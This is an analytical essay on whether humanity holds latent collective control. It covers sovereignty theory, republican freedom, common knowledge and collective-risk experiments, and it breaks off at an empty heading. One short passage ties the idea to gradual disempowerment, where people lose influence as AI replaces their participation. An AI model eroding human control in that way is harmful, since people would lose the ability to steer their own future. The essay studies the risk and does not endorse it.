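# Can humanity control its course when it has to? Latent collective control and the evidence from crises

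## What is the difference between having collective control and using it?

Collective control is a group's ability to choose its future and then bring it about. A village that digs a drainage ditch has some, and so does a parliament that raises the school-leaving age. Writers on the long-run future disagree about whether humanity as a whole has any. Nobody voted for agriculture or the industrial revolution, and no body existed that could have held the vote. Yet societies have at times reorganised themselves within months once they saw a danger plainly, as several did in the Second World War and again in early 2020. This rapid redirection of a society's people, money and production to one urgent goal is called mobilization. These observations are compatible if people use only part of the control available to them.

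### The claim that nobody has ever steered

Tom Murphy, a physicist, states the sceptical view plainly in *The Ride of Our Lives* (2022), a post on his blog Do the Math. He compares humanity's path to an amusement park ride with an ornamental steering wheel that gives children a pleasant illusion of control. His argument rests on competition. Tribes that used fire could cook food that others could not eat, keep warm, flush out game and attack their rivals, so tribes that declined fire faded. Farming peoples stored surpluses and could support full-time soldiers, so peoples who declined to farm lost out, especially on valuable land. Murphy applies the same reasoning to science, fossil fuels, markets and democracy. He calls such technologies "obligate", meaning that a society must adopt them or lose to those that do, a term he borrows from Daniel Schmachtenberger, the podcast guest who inspired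 the post. On Murphy's account, people discussed these changes along the way, but their discussions did not determine the outcome, though they may have believed otherwise.

Murphy's argument explains much about which technologies spread, but it supports a weaker conclusion about control than the one he draws. Every tribe may have chosen fire deliberately, even though nobody chose the pattern across all the tribes. The argument also holds only if rivals cannot bind one another, because a joint refusal that everyone could enforce would remove the penalty for refusing. And competition does not push anyone towards dangers that bring no advantage, such as floods, though the argument still applies when the danger comes from something profitable, such as fossil fuels. Murphy says people have never exercised agency over their route, but that they "never really had to", and his Do the Math post ends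 with the hope that they might still learn.

*The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D, 2024) takes a more moderate view. It argues that physics, biological evolution and early culture shaped the world blindly, whereas people today can look ahead. People plan buildings and run mass vaccination campaigns, but they seldom try to shape something as large as international politics fifty years from now, and they often fail when they do. The essay names three barriers: people understand little of how their actions affect distant outcomes, many care more about near ones, and they struggle to work together towards common goals. Forces that nobody chose shape much of the world instead. For example, markets added up individual preferences for meat and produced factory farms that many people find repugnant. The essay also lists deliberate attempts to shape the world, including the framing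 of the US constitution, the abolition of slavery and the founding of the United Nations. Some succeeded in part, and all had important consequences that their makers did not expect.

They describe these barriers as differences of degree. Such barriers can rise and fall, and a visible danger might lower some of them quickly. Concern is the most likely to change, since even people who never think about river levels will worry about them once water reaches the street. Coordination may improve as well, because an emergency gives people a common aim. Foresight probably improves least, because people do not learn how a complicated system behaves by being frightened.

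The reply to both kinds of sceptic is therefore that people use little control over the large course of events, but much more becomes available once the stakes are clear. Schubert (2016) makes a related argument about forecasting in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*. "Sleepwalk bias" is the tendency to predict that people will walk into a disaster without reacting to it. Schubert's examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert a revolution, forecasts of exhausted resources, and the fear that computers would fail when their clocks reached the year 2000. He suggests that the bias arises because extending a trend is easier than working out how people would respond to it, and because forecasters often blur predictions and warnings. He offers the bias as one consideration to weigh against others and accepts that societies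 do sometimes sleepwalk. His examples are hand-picked, so they cannot show how often people react in time.

### Exercised and latent control

Exercised control is control a group is using to set goals and achieve them. Latent control is control a group is not using but could use if it saw reason to. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does. A lottery winner gets what she wanted but does not control the outcome, because no honest player can win reliably. What counts as attainable changes with circumstances. A moon landing was out of reach for most of history but had become plausible by the middle of the twentieth century.

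The "entity" is whoever sets the goal, and the "system" is whatever the entity uses to reach it. The two can overlap. When the United States set the goal of putting a man on the moon, the system it used included up to 400,000 workers, most of whom were Americans and therefore also part of the entity.

An entity in control has to meet four requirements:

- It can set goals, and reset them when they fail or stop making sense.
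- Its system has a working control loop, which senses what is happening, selects a response, carries it out, and senses again to register what has changed.
- The system has requisite variety, a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby for enough capacity to counter whatever the surroundings throw at it. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it. So does a strong heater whose thermostat takes one reading a year.
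- The goals of the parts are sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. A delivery company does not steer each truck, but it controls its deliveries so long as its drivers have reason to arrive on time.

The delivery company example also bears on a more radical scepticism, which denies that anyone can control a social system at all. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that outsiders can perturb a political system but never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that a person who understands how a system responds, and who can intervene so that it reliably moves towards what she wants, has control in the sense that matters, even if that control is imperfect. That seems right, and it sets a sensible standard for societies, since it doesn't require anyone to command every citizen.

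Chin and colleagues come close to the distinction between latent and exercised control when they separate intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do. Suppose someone has set a powerful heater never to run at full power. In a blizzard, the spare power counts as latent control only if someone can lift the limit before the pipes freeze. Unused capacity is therefore only part of latent control. A country full of factories has latent control over its defence if it also has some way to redirect them.

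In their notation, *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes when the goal *g* is plausible and the system *s* would reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of *g* if *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes for some system *s* available to it. A group exercises that control when it has adopted *g* and is running such a system. Its control is latent when such a system is available but the group has not adopted *g* or is not running the system.

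The main difficulty is deciding what counts as "within its reach", because the system usually does not exist yet. People have to assemble it from offices, machines and habits that served other purposes, and they have to do so before the damage is done. Political philosophers have long argued over whether unused power still counts as power. Hobbes's image of a sleeping sovereign and Philip Pettit's idea of virtual control, which means being ready to intervene, both address this question.

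Chin and colleagues argue that humanity as a whole has no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop. Its goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and imitating one another. Chin and colleagues still think humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" through history. Their best example is the ozone layer. People detected that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover.

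Other cases from Chin and colleagues are weaker. In third-century Rome, Christians nursed plague victims whom pagans left to die, and Christianity grew. Chin and colleagues present this as a society adopting better goals, but Murphy could describe it as a practice that spread because it helped its adherents survive, without anyone directing it. The ambiguity arises because Chin and colleagues' framework lets observers infer a group's goals from its behaviour, so almost any outcome can count as something the group wanted. A goal that people stated before they reached it is much better evidence that they exercised control, and by that standard humanity has had few successes.

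### What latent control needs

To turn latent control into action, people must notice the danger, expect others to act, have a way to decide, have resources and cooperation, and have enough time.

Suppose a town stands behind a levee on a river that last flooded forty years ago, and nobody there thinks about floods. One morning an upstream gauge registers a crest that will reach the town in ten hours. The water will spill over the levee unless the residents raise an 800-metre stretch with sandbags. The job takes about 3,000 hours of work, so three hundred people could finish it in time.

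If nobody reads the river gauge, residents learn of the flood only when water reaches the street. Even if they have all read it, each still has to guess what the others will do. An unfinished wall protects nobody, so a resident who expects only thirty helpers, too few to finish it, does better to load the car and leave. A siren or a packed meeting in the school hall helps because each resident then knows that the others have heard the news too.

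Someone then has to decide where the wall goes and whose field the sand comes from. A mayor with emergency powers might decide in minutes, but two councils on opposite banks might never agree, because each knows that a higher wall on one side sends more water to the other. The town also needs bags, trucks, and people who will carry the bags to the levee when they would rather stack them on their own doorsteps. Finally, there has to be enough time. With six hours' warning, the same three hundred people would put in 1,800 hours of work and leave the wall about 320 metres short.

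Some shortfalls can be offset. Five hundred volunteers would have made up for the late warning, provided there was enough sand, but if nobody reads the gauge, no number of volunteers can make up for it.

Four of the conditions closely match parts of the framework of Chin and colleagues. Noticing corresponds to sensing, and having a way to decide corresponds to the middle of the control loop. Resources and time are kinds of variety, and cooperation depends on alignment. Expecting others to act has no direct counterpart, and Chin and colleagues leave situations where one actor's best move depends on what others do for further work. Latent control requires this condition because someone has to act first in a group that is not yet acting.

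The five conditions also let an observer assess latent control before a crisis. Without them, anyone could say of any failure that the people could have prevented it if they had really wanted to. In a dry summer, an observer can look at the town's gauge, the mayor's powers and the sand pit, and estimate what the residents could do in a flood. The observer might also find that latent control has shrunk. If the council stops paying for the gauge and the pit closes, the town is less able to respond to a flood, though this won't affect daily life until the river rises.

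### Control by whom?

Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so nations, coalitions of states and the species need to be considered separately. A nation usually has a government that can tax, conscript and punish, so several of the five conditions have an office responsible for them. A coalition has to persuade its members, any of which may refuse to join or later leave. The species has no such office and acts through states, firms and crowds whose purposes only partly overlap.

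Success at one level can mean failure at another. A country that turns its industry over to war demonstrates latent control at the national level, but if its enemy does the same, humanity is using its strength to destroy itself. Chin and colleagues count war among the things the species does against its own betterment.

Murphy's argument about competition also applies most strongly between nations. If one government bans a dangerous but profitable practice, the practice can move abroad. A coalition can solve that problem if it includes everyone whose conduct decides the outcome. For some dangers that means a handful of producers, and for others nearly the whole world, so a treaty's success against one danger is weak evidence that a treaty would work against another. States that fail to agree on a common policy may still be able to protect their own citizens, so that failure is also weak evidence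 about what each state can do alone.

The distinction matters for AI because of an objection that Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee (2021), that humanity cannot lose control it never had. But if latent control is real, people could lose it while their daily lives and governments looked much the same. This is one way to understand gradual disempowerment, the thesis that people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces their participation.

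## Can a power that is never used count as control?

People can lose latent control only if they can have control without using it. A homeowner with a fire extinguisher in her kitchen has some control over fires there, even if she never uses it. But it would be odd to say that the passengers on a railway platform control it, even though together they could overpower any one of them. Political philosophers faced this problem when they asked how a people could hold supreme power in a state that others run from day to day.

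### The sleeping sovereign

In *The Sleeping Sovereign*, the historian Richard Tuck traces the idea to a distinction between sovereignty and government that the French jurist Jean Bodin drew in 1566. A sovereign settles the basic legal structure of a society, and a government makes policy within it. Tuck thinks Bodin mainly wanted to defend the independence of the French *parlements*, the regional courts. But if one body can be sovereign while another governs, nobody can tell who is sovereign by watching who gives the orders. *The People Reconsidered*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq's 2016 review of Tuck's book, explains that Bodin drew on Roman examples. Bodin thought Rome remained a democracy even while dictators exercised power.

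The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius refused to look for a deeper sovereign behind a government. He held that we know powers by their operations, so powers with the same effects should have the same name. On that principle, it is hard to count someone who never acts as sovereign.

Thomas Hobbes gave the idea its most precise form in chapter 7 of *On the Citizen* (1642). He imagines an assembly of the whole people that elects a monarch for a limited time and then goes home. Who is sovereign in the meantime depends on what the people arranged before they left:

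- If they fixed a time and place to meet after the monarch's death, they remain sovereign. The monarch has the use of their power in the way a tenant has the use of a house.
- If they also kept the right to meet during the monarch's term, as the Romans did when they appointed dictators, the monarch is only their chief minister. They can dismiss him early.
- If they arranged no further meeting, they are no longer a people in Hobbes's sense, only a crowd of individuals.
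- If they agreed to meet only when the monarch summons them, they have dissolved themselves at once and the monarch holds everything. His promise to summon them does not help, because the body to which he made it no longer exists.

Hobbes compares the interval between a people's meetings to a king's sleep, when commands stop but the power to command remains. A people that cannot meet again is like a man who will never wake. As Huq notes, Hobbes calls what the people keep between meetings a "power" and not an "act". They lose this power if they lose their only means of deciding together, or if someone else gains control of it, even if they keep all their members, wealth and opinions.

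However, Hobbes's test is for the right to rule, so passing it does not show the ability that latent control requires. An assembly with a set date for its next meeting is still sovereign in Hobbes's view, but it will not meet if soldiers bar the doors.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau turned the distinction into a case for democracy in large modern states. In his *Letters from the Mountain* (1764) he told the citizens of Geneva that they were merchants and artisans, too busy to govern themselves continuously as ancient peoples had. As Tuck reads him, Rousseau wanted citizens to vote on fundamental laws and leave everything else, even decisions about war, to a government. But Rousseau also saw that part-time sovereigns are easy to deceive. Because citizens watch their government less, he argued, its design should make intrigues easier to see and public efforts easier to carry out. He had less interest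 in discussion, and his ideal was for well-informed citizens to vote without communicating with one another beforehand.

Massachusetts tried something close to this in May 1778. Its legislature, the General Court, put a draft constitution to the voters, who rejected it by about five to one. Delaware's constitution, by contrast, took effect on the final vote of a convention. The Massachusetts vote looks like a sovereign waking, though the legislature chose the moment and wrote the question. The example is still persuasive because the voters refused a document that their own government had drafted, and that government had to accept the refusal. Two years later a specially elected convention produced another constitution, which took effect after the towns voted on it.

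The later history of the United States is less encouraging. Article V of the federal constitution provides no way to amend it without the consent of Congress or the states. Huq infers from Tuck's analysis that the American people may have exercised sovereignty once and then denied themselves the chance to do so again. They would then resemble the people Hobbes describes who can meet only when summoned.

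Reviewers have doubted whether there is a sleeping sovereign to wake. Huq points to social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences combine into group decisions. Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into a consistent group ranking can satisfy a short list of modest conditions. What "the people" want may therefore depend on the procedure for asking them. Martin Loughlin, reviewing Tuck in the London Review of Books, asks how a dormant sovereign maintains its will and who gave it an institutional shape. He charges Tuck with confusing the sovereign, a body that might sleep, with sovereignty, which he takes to be the authority of the whole political relationship between a people and its institutions. Sovereignty in that sense is always active. Writing shortly before the British referendum on membership of the European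 Union, Loughlin denied that the vote would awaken the sovereign, because a governing party had called it at a time of its own choosing to manage its internal divisions.

Loughlin's last point also weakens the Massachusetts example, but only slightly, because the legislature wanted a yes and got a no. The other doubts count against the idea that a people has one will about everything. Latent control requires much less. Residents who disagree about taxes, schools and religion can still agree to keep the river out of the town.

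### Control without interference

Philip Pettit asks what it is like to live under unused power. He is the leading modern defender of republicanism, the view that freedom means not being subject to anyone else's power. Republicans call such subjection domination. In *Program for a Progressive Politics*, Pettit (2009) uses the example of a rider who lets the reins hang slack. The horse goes where it likes, but the rider is still in control because he can pull on the reins as soon as it turns the wrong way. Pettit calls this virtual control.

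It is also possible to interfere with someone without controlling him. The sailors who tie Ulysses to the mast do so on his instructions, so he is the one in control. Pettit wants citizens to control their government's interference in the same way.

Unlike Hobbes's sleeper, the rider is awake, and when the reins are slack she stays in control only while she watches where the horse is going. Pettit accordingly requires citizens to keep themselves informed between elections, form or support groups that specialise in public issues, and challenge particular decisions. On his account, a power may go unused for years, but somebody has to put time and attention into keeping it usable.

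Pettit also separates control from influence. Someone who wanders into a busy junction waving his arms influences the traffic, while a police officer who stands there and imposes a pattern on the traffic controls it. In *Democratic control*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2013) therefore requires more of a democracy than popular influence. The influence must belong to each citizen individually, it must not depend on anyone's goodwill, and it must be effective. It must also push the state in a direction that people find acceptable.

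Pettit does not require the people to intend that direction jointly, which he regards as too demanding. Joint intention would require a people with coherent aims, and nothing ensures that millions of voters will have them. For example, voters might be split into three equal groups. The first would raise taxes, keep spending as it is and balance the budget. The second would keep taxes as they are, cut spending and balance the budget. The third would keep both taxes and spending as they are and run a deficit. Each group is consistent, but there are majorities for keeping taxes, keeping spending and balancing the budget, and no government could do all three. A people can still rule out policies that it finds intolerable, and Pettit's weaker standard requires little more than that.

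Virtual control also offers an answer to Grotius, because an unused power often has visible effects. Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, describe a wife under traditional family law whose husband can legally forbid her to take a job. He never would, and she is confident of that. But employers who are unsure whether he would have less reason to recruit her, so she has less reason to learn a trade. Similarly, governments adjust their conduct when they expect voters or protesters to react to an abuse.

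An unused power can influence governments, firms and husbands because they can anticipate its use. It has no such effect on collective dangers like floods and viruses, so a town's ability to build a flood wall gives no protection until somebody builds the wall. Even where an unused power does deter, a false belief in it would deter equally well until someone tested it. A government's good behaviour is therefore only indirect evidence that its citizens could resist it.

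### Simpson's objection

Pettit's theory requires the people to have power over the state, although they have no common organisation apart from it. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that this power proves far too much. His argument runs as follows:

1. A person is free only if something external constrains everyone who could interfere with her. Their kindness or moral conviction is not enough, because either may change.
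2. The state can interfere with everyone, so something outside the state must constrain it. In the end that can only be the people.
3. The people are not an organised agent. They have power over the state because enough of them could coordinate to resist it, if necessary by revolution.
4. The possibility of coordinating is therefore enough to give an unorganised collection of individuals a real power.
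5. Countless collections of individuals could coordinate to attack or obstruct any given person, whatever the law says.
6. When nothing but their own restraint holds them back, the first premise says that she is not free.
7. So nobody who lives among other people is ever free in the republican sense.

A republican who avoids the conclusion by denying the fourth step seems to have to give up the third as well. If the mere possibility of coordinating gives nobody any power, then the people have no power over the state, and the state dominates everyone.

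Simpson supports the argument with the case of a slave who has three masters. No master can interfere with the slave alone, but any two could do so together. Although all three are benevolent, Simpson says the slave is still unfree, because he does what he wants only with their joint permission and would be wise to keep their favor. Simpson then describes a Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. In earlier years the villagers might have lynched him for it, but they have since come to reject caste, and he now draws water without thinking of danger. Only their convictions have changed, however, and on Pettit's principles convictions do not count as protection.

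Simpson argues that unorganised groups have powers, using the example of holidaymakers on a beach who see a swimmer in trouble and could pull him out by forming a human chain. If someone shouts "Can we save him?", it would be wrong to answer no merely because the chain does not exist yet. Simpson generalises this into the Can Do Together test, under which a group has the power to bring about a result when that result would follow if every member willed it, by coordinating, with everything else held fixed as far as possible.

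Simpson concludes that republicans should give up the first premise and accept that freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue. The fourth step is the important one for latent control. If the mere possibility of coordination amounted to power, humanity would already have latent control over war, since wars would end if everyone decided together to stop fighting. We could then learn nothing about any real society from the concept of latent control.

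### What possibility leaves out

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that groups that might coordinate differ greatly in what they are able to do. They describe a woman who runs through a city park each evening. Any two of the many people living along her route could attack her successfully, though none could do it alone. But even if two of them, picked at random, both wanted to attack her and would gladly cooperate, Lovett and Pettit say the pair would still lack the ability, because neither knows about the other. To act as a team, each would have to know that the other shares the aim, and know that this knowledge is mutual. They would also need a plan that is obvious to both, such as a time and place to meet. In a healthy society, even asking around is dangerous, because most people would be horrified.

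Lovett and Pettit call a group that meets these conditions a capable team. Its members need not want to do anything together now, but if they came to share a wish, they would know that they shared it and how to act on it. Their example of a team that dominates is the white customers who fill a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. When a Black customer walks in, everyone there knows that if one of the white customers orders him out, the others will help enforce the order. They have that power over him even if nobody gives the order.

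The beach case fits this account well. The holidaymakers can all see the swimmer and one another, and joining hands is an obvious plan. They have the power to rescue him because these conditions are already in place, as they are not for the two strangers in the park. Simpson's test misses this difference because we apply it by imagining that the members will the result "by coordinating", which assumes they have solved the hardest part of the problem.

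Ingham and Lovett make a similar reply with a simple game. Two people would like to stop a third from doing something, and they succeed only if both contribute. Contributing costs each of them *c*. Success is worth *v*₁ to the first and *v*₂ to the second. The third person gives way only to a joint effort, so the payoffs to the pair are:

| | Second contributes | Second holds back |
|---|---|---|
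| **First contributes** | *v*₁ − *c*, *v*₂ − *c* | −*c*, 0 |
| **First holds back** | 0, −*c* | 0, 0 |

Suppose both people value success more than the effort of contributing. Each does best by contributing if they expect the other to contribute, and by holding back if they expect the other to hold back, however much they care about success. Mutual contribution and mutual holding back are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither person can gain by changing course alone. Ingham and Lovett say that a group has an ability only if its members would in fact act together, provided that each cared enough about the result. The pair passes this test and counts as a team in the cooperative equilibrium, but it is a "mere multitude" in the other, even though only the two people's expectations keep them from cooperating.

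The result is stark because each person is certain about what the other will do. Suppose instead that the first member thinks there is a probability *p* that the second will contribute. Contributing is then worth *pv*₁ − *c* on average, and holding back is worth nothing, so she should contribute when *p* is greater than *c*/*v*₁. If success is worth ten times the cost of contributing, a 10 per cent chance of help is enough to break even. This is one reason why people who would never cooperate over a small danger may do so over a grave one. Cooperation is harder when the task needs more people. If it needs twenty others and each is 90 per cent likely to turn up independently, the chance that all of them will is about 12 per cent. With fifty others it is about half of one per cent, and success would have to be worth nearly two hundred times the cost to justify contributing. Real tasks can usually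 tolerate some absences. A flood wall, for example, does not fail because one volunteer is missing.

Both replies allow for popular control of government under certain conditions. Ingham and Lovett require institutions through which people can act, such as elections, and a political culture in which citizens feel a duty to do their part and trust that enough others will do the same. They think the subjects of traditional European monarchies normally lacked both, which is why successful revolutions were rare. Lovett and Pettit add civic groups that watch the government and know how to organise resistance, and the memory of past protests that succeeded, which gives people a plan to copy. They concede that some democracies don't meet the conditions, either because the authorities frighten people out of supporting a challenge or because people have stopped caring about abuses.

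Ingham and Lovett also argue that a people able to resist an abusive government need not be able to gang up on an individual, because the norms that bring protesters together would turn the same people against a persecutor. This seems right about a decent society, but it depends on the norms. Ingham and Lovett themselves mention that consumers in the civil rights era boycotted shops that had voluntarily desegregated, using their joint power against a just cause. Latent control therefore has to be assessed one goal at a time, since a society may be able to defend its constitution but unable to ration petrol.

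Simpson replied in *Freedom and Trust* (2019). In the wider debate about domination, Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) takes up a rival proposal by Niko Kolodny, who argues that the wrong lies in being placed beneath others, not in their power to interfere. Whoever is right about freedom, the exchange yields a usable standard for collective ability. A group has an ability only when its members would succeed if they all acted and are likely to act once they care enough.

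### Latent groups and common knowledge

The economist Mancur Olson had reached a harsher conclusion in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Each person's help is needed in the game above, but in a large group it usually makes almost no difference, and a member can enjoy the result without contributing. Suppose that 500 people can each spend 100 pounds on a common defence, and that each contribution produces 1,000 pounds of benefit spread evenly over all of them. If everyone pays, each receives 1,000 pounds and comes out 900 ahead. But each person gets back only 2 pounds from her own contribution, so she is 98 pounds better off keeping her money, whatever the others do.

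Olson called large groups in this position latent groups. They have a capacity for action, but he thought they could mobilise it only with "selective incentives", rewards or penalties that fall on individuals according to whether they contribute. In the example, a fine of more than 98 pounds would be enough. States likewise make taxes compulsory, because even patriotic citizens do not fund an army by voluntary gifts. Olson expected less trouble in small groups, because one member may gain enough to pay the full cost alone, and because members notice who is shirking.

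Olson's 500 would hold back even if they were completely sure of one another, unlike the strangers in the park, who would each act if they were sure of the other. A society that faces a flood or an invasion usually has a government that can penalise those who hold back. But a government is unlikely to fine citizens for failing to protest against it, so the people's control over their government has to rest on a sense of duty and on what neighbours think of those who stay at home. Olson's theory therefore gives more reason to doubt the people's power over the state than to doubt a state's power to mobilise its people.

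Common knowledge matters most where people are willing to act but unsure of one another. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose closing a floodgate takes two neighbours. Each reads a private text about the flood, but neither knows whether the other has read theirs. If the first writes "I'm going", she can't be sure that the second has read it, and if he replies, he can't be sure that his reply arrived. A siren removes these doubts because each neighbour knows that the other can hear it too.

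On Lovett and Pettit's account, people have common knowledge if they hold the first few levels of belief about one another's beliefs and would not reject the further levels if the question came up. So it doesn't require anyone to work through an endless series of thoughts about other people's thoughts, which nobody does.

Ingham and Lovett return to Simpson's village to show how much difference this makes. If every villager rejects caste and believes that the others do too, a villager who privately came to support it would expect no backing and would leave the Dalit alone. But if everyone takes for granted that villagers still enforce caste, the Dalit at the well is in danger even if the people around him have all rejected it. The villagers' power to act together depends on what they expect of one another as well as on what they want.

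The same reasoning applies to public goals. A majority may be willing to make sacrifices but do nothing because each member thinks she is in a minority. Surveys have found that people misjudge one another's support in this way. Rousseau's silent voters would avoid this problem only when the returning officer read out the result, because they would all learn at the same moment what the others thought. A government can therefore weaken its citizens without changing their opinions, by banning meetings or falsifying the count.

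### Powers that vanish when they are needed

Under Ingham and Lovett's conditional standard, a group has an ability when its members would act if they cared enough. Philosophers once hoped to define all dispositions this way. On the simplest such definition, a wire is live if current would flow from it when a conductor touched it. In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin published a counterexample, an imaginary device called an electro-fink that senses when a conductor is about to touch a wire. Attached to a live wire, the device can cut the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live as long as nobody touches it, but no current would flow if someone did. The device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live at the instant of contact, so current would flow even though the wire was dead until then.

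David Lewis repaired the definition a few years later. Roughly, he held that a thing has a disposition if some property it now has would produce the response, provided the thing kept that property for long enough after the trigger. By this definition, Martin's wire is live now, as intuition suggests, because it would pass current if it stayed as it is.

A society's powers can also be finkish, disappearing just when they are needed. A town may keep 20,000 sandbags in a riverside shed, where the first high water carries them off. Its emergency volunteers may all live in the streets that flood first. Citizens may be able to organise a protest by phone within hours, but lose that ability when the government shuts down the network on the morning they try. An inspector visiting on an ordinary day would find all of these resources in place.

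Lewis's definition would credit the town with a real capacity that the flood then destroys. That may be the best description of the sandbags, but it is the wrong standard for control, because people want latent control for emergencies, and the emergency is exactly when this capacity is missing. If a group has control it "could use if it saw reason to", it must still be able to use that control once the reason arises. The town with the riverside shed therefore has no latent control over floods of that height, however many sandbags it has stored.

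Conversely, people with no plan, no leader and little trust in one another may acquire all three because a disaster strikes in plain view and everyone sees everyone else responding. Lovett and Pettit would not credit such people with the ability to act together beforehand. They say that Simpson's benevolent masters lack the power to interfere if the conditions for teamwork are missing, even when a short conversation would supply that power. Simpson reports that Pettit's earlier work similarly requires a capacity to be "more or less ready to be exercised" before it threatens anyone's freedom. This rule is reasonable for deciding who is dominated today, but it is too strict for latent control, because people usually have to improvise part of their response. Whether they would reliably finish in time depends on the danger. If people need a month to build an organisation, their ability to build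 it counts as a capacity to respond to a slow epidemic, but not to a flash flood.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a society's capacity is sound or finkish until someone calls on it. Drills help a little, since they can reveal a missing key or a shed in the wrong place, but they don't reproduce the fear of a real emergency or an opponent's efforts to make the response fail. Occasions when people faced a similar danger and had to act provide better evidence.

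## Do people cooperate once a danger is clear?

Real emergencies are too few and too different from one another to show which features of a danger make people cooperate. Researchers have therefore simulated dangers in laboratory games, where they can change one feature at a time and repeat the game with new groups. Players lose real money if their group does too little.

### The collective-risk game

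*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game that many later studies adapt. Six students each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep the money they have not contributed. If it falls short, they lose that money with a probability they know from the start. Players never get their contributions back, because the fund pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

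A fair share is €20 each, or €2 a round. Thirty groups played, ten at each of three probabilities of loss.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Average payoff from giving nothing in a group that fails | Payoff from a fair share in a group that succeeds | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

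Players who cared only about money were right to take a 10 per cent risk, so the bottom row is not evidence against cooperation. At 50 per cent, the two courses pay the same on average. The 90 per cent groups are the real test because everyone in them stood to gain a great deal from success, yet half of these groups failed. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the study, told the news agency IPS that the groups that failed might learn to do better if they played again. A society would not have that chance with a danger it can meet only once.

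### Why it matters where the threshold lies

Olson's 500 contributors held back because each person's money made almost no difference. A threshold can change this, because the contribution that completes the target determines whether the group succeeds. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the idea with 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought, of either kind, paid €0.05 to every player, and each player lost €15 unless the group bought enough chips. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

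Suppose everyone knows that the group needs exactly 150 chips, and the other nine players have bought 15 each. If the tenth player also buys 15, she spends €6, gets €0.75 back from her own chips and avoids the €15 loss, so she ends up €9.75 better off than if she had bought none. If the others have bought nothing, she cannot reach the target alone and should buy nothing either. Everyone buying 15 chips and everyone buying none are both equilibria, and all the players prefer the first. This is a coordination problem, which the players can solve if they trust one another to buy their share.

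Now suppose that the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, and a spinning wheel picks it after everyone has bought. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 payment, an expensive chip returns €0.20 to the player who spent €1 on it, so she does better to keep her euro, even though the chip would return €2 to the ten players together. This is Olson's free-rider problem again, although the expected threshold is still 150 and the loss is still €15.

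More generally, if the possible thresholds span *R* chips, an expensive chip returns 15/*R* + 0.05 euros to its buyer. That exceeds its price only when *R* is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared groups with *R* above and below this value.

| Chips needed | Return to the buyer of a €1 chip | Groups that made themselves safe |
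|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the chip that completes the target | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. Behaviour therefore changed sharply near the point the theory predicted.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss had no such effect. In the 2012 experiment, all ten groups that knew the threshold, but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, avoided disaster. When players knew the threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82 per cent bought fewer, and the average group proposed 166 chips but bought 77. Cooperation was fragile even with a known threshold, because in each of the two groups that failed,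 one player bought far fewer chips than pledged.

An obvious danger is therefore not clear in the relevant sense unless people also know how much action is enough. The residents behind the levee know this if the gauge shows the height of the crest, but no gauge shows a comparable figure for the collapse of a fishery or an ice sheet.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether a late warning could help. They had 240 people at an Australian university play the ten-round game in groups of six, with $40 each and a 90 per cent loss for failure. Some groups knew that the target was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of these received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. The average chance of avoiding disaster was 90 per cent with a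 known target and 42 per cent with an uncertain one. It was 38 per cent when the warning narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, and 61 per cent when it narrowed the range to between $108 and $132. With ten groups in each condition, the improvement after the more precise warning could easily be luck.

Uncertainty damaged cooperation less than the fall from 90 to 42 per cent suggests. Groups that knew the target gave $119 on average, and groups that did not gave $101. Even if the second set had given $119, their chance of reaching the target would have been only about 50 per cent, because it could have been as high as $240. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that the best total for a group under that uncertainty was about $107, and that the total would have been about $11 if players had each looked after themselves. The uncertain groups came close to $107, so they cooperated quite well.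 One likely reason is that they saw what everyone gave in each round, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players had only promises to rely on.

The groups with the precise warning made a different mistake. They could have made themselves completely safe by giving $132, or $22 per person, but they gave $124 on average, and only two of the ten groups reached that amount. They behaved as if they needed to protect themselves only against the most likely outcome, not the worst one.

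### Pledges, unequal wealth and votes

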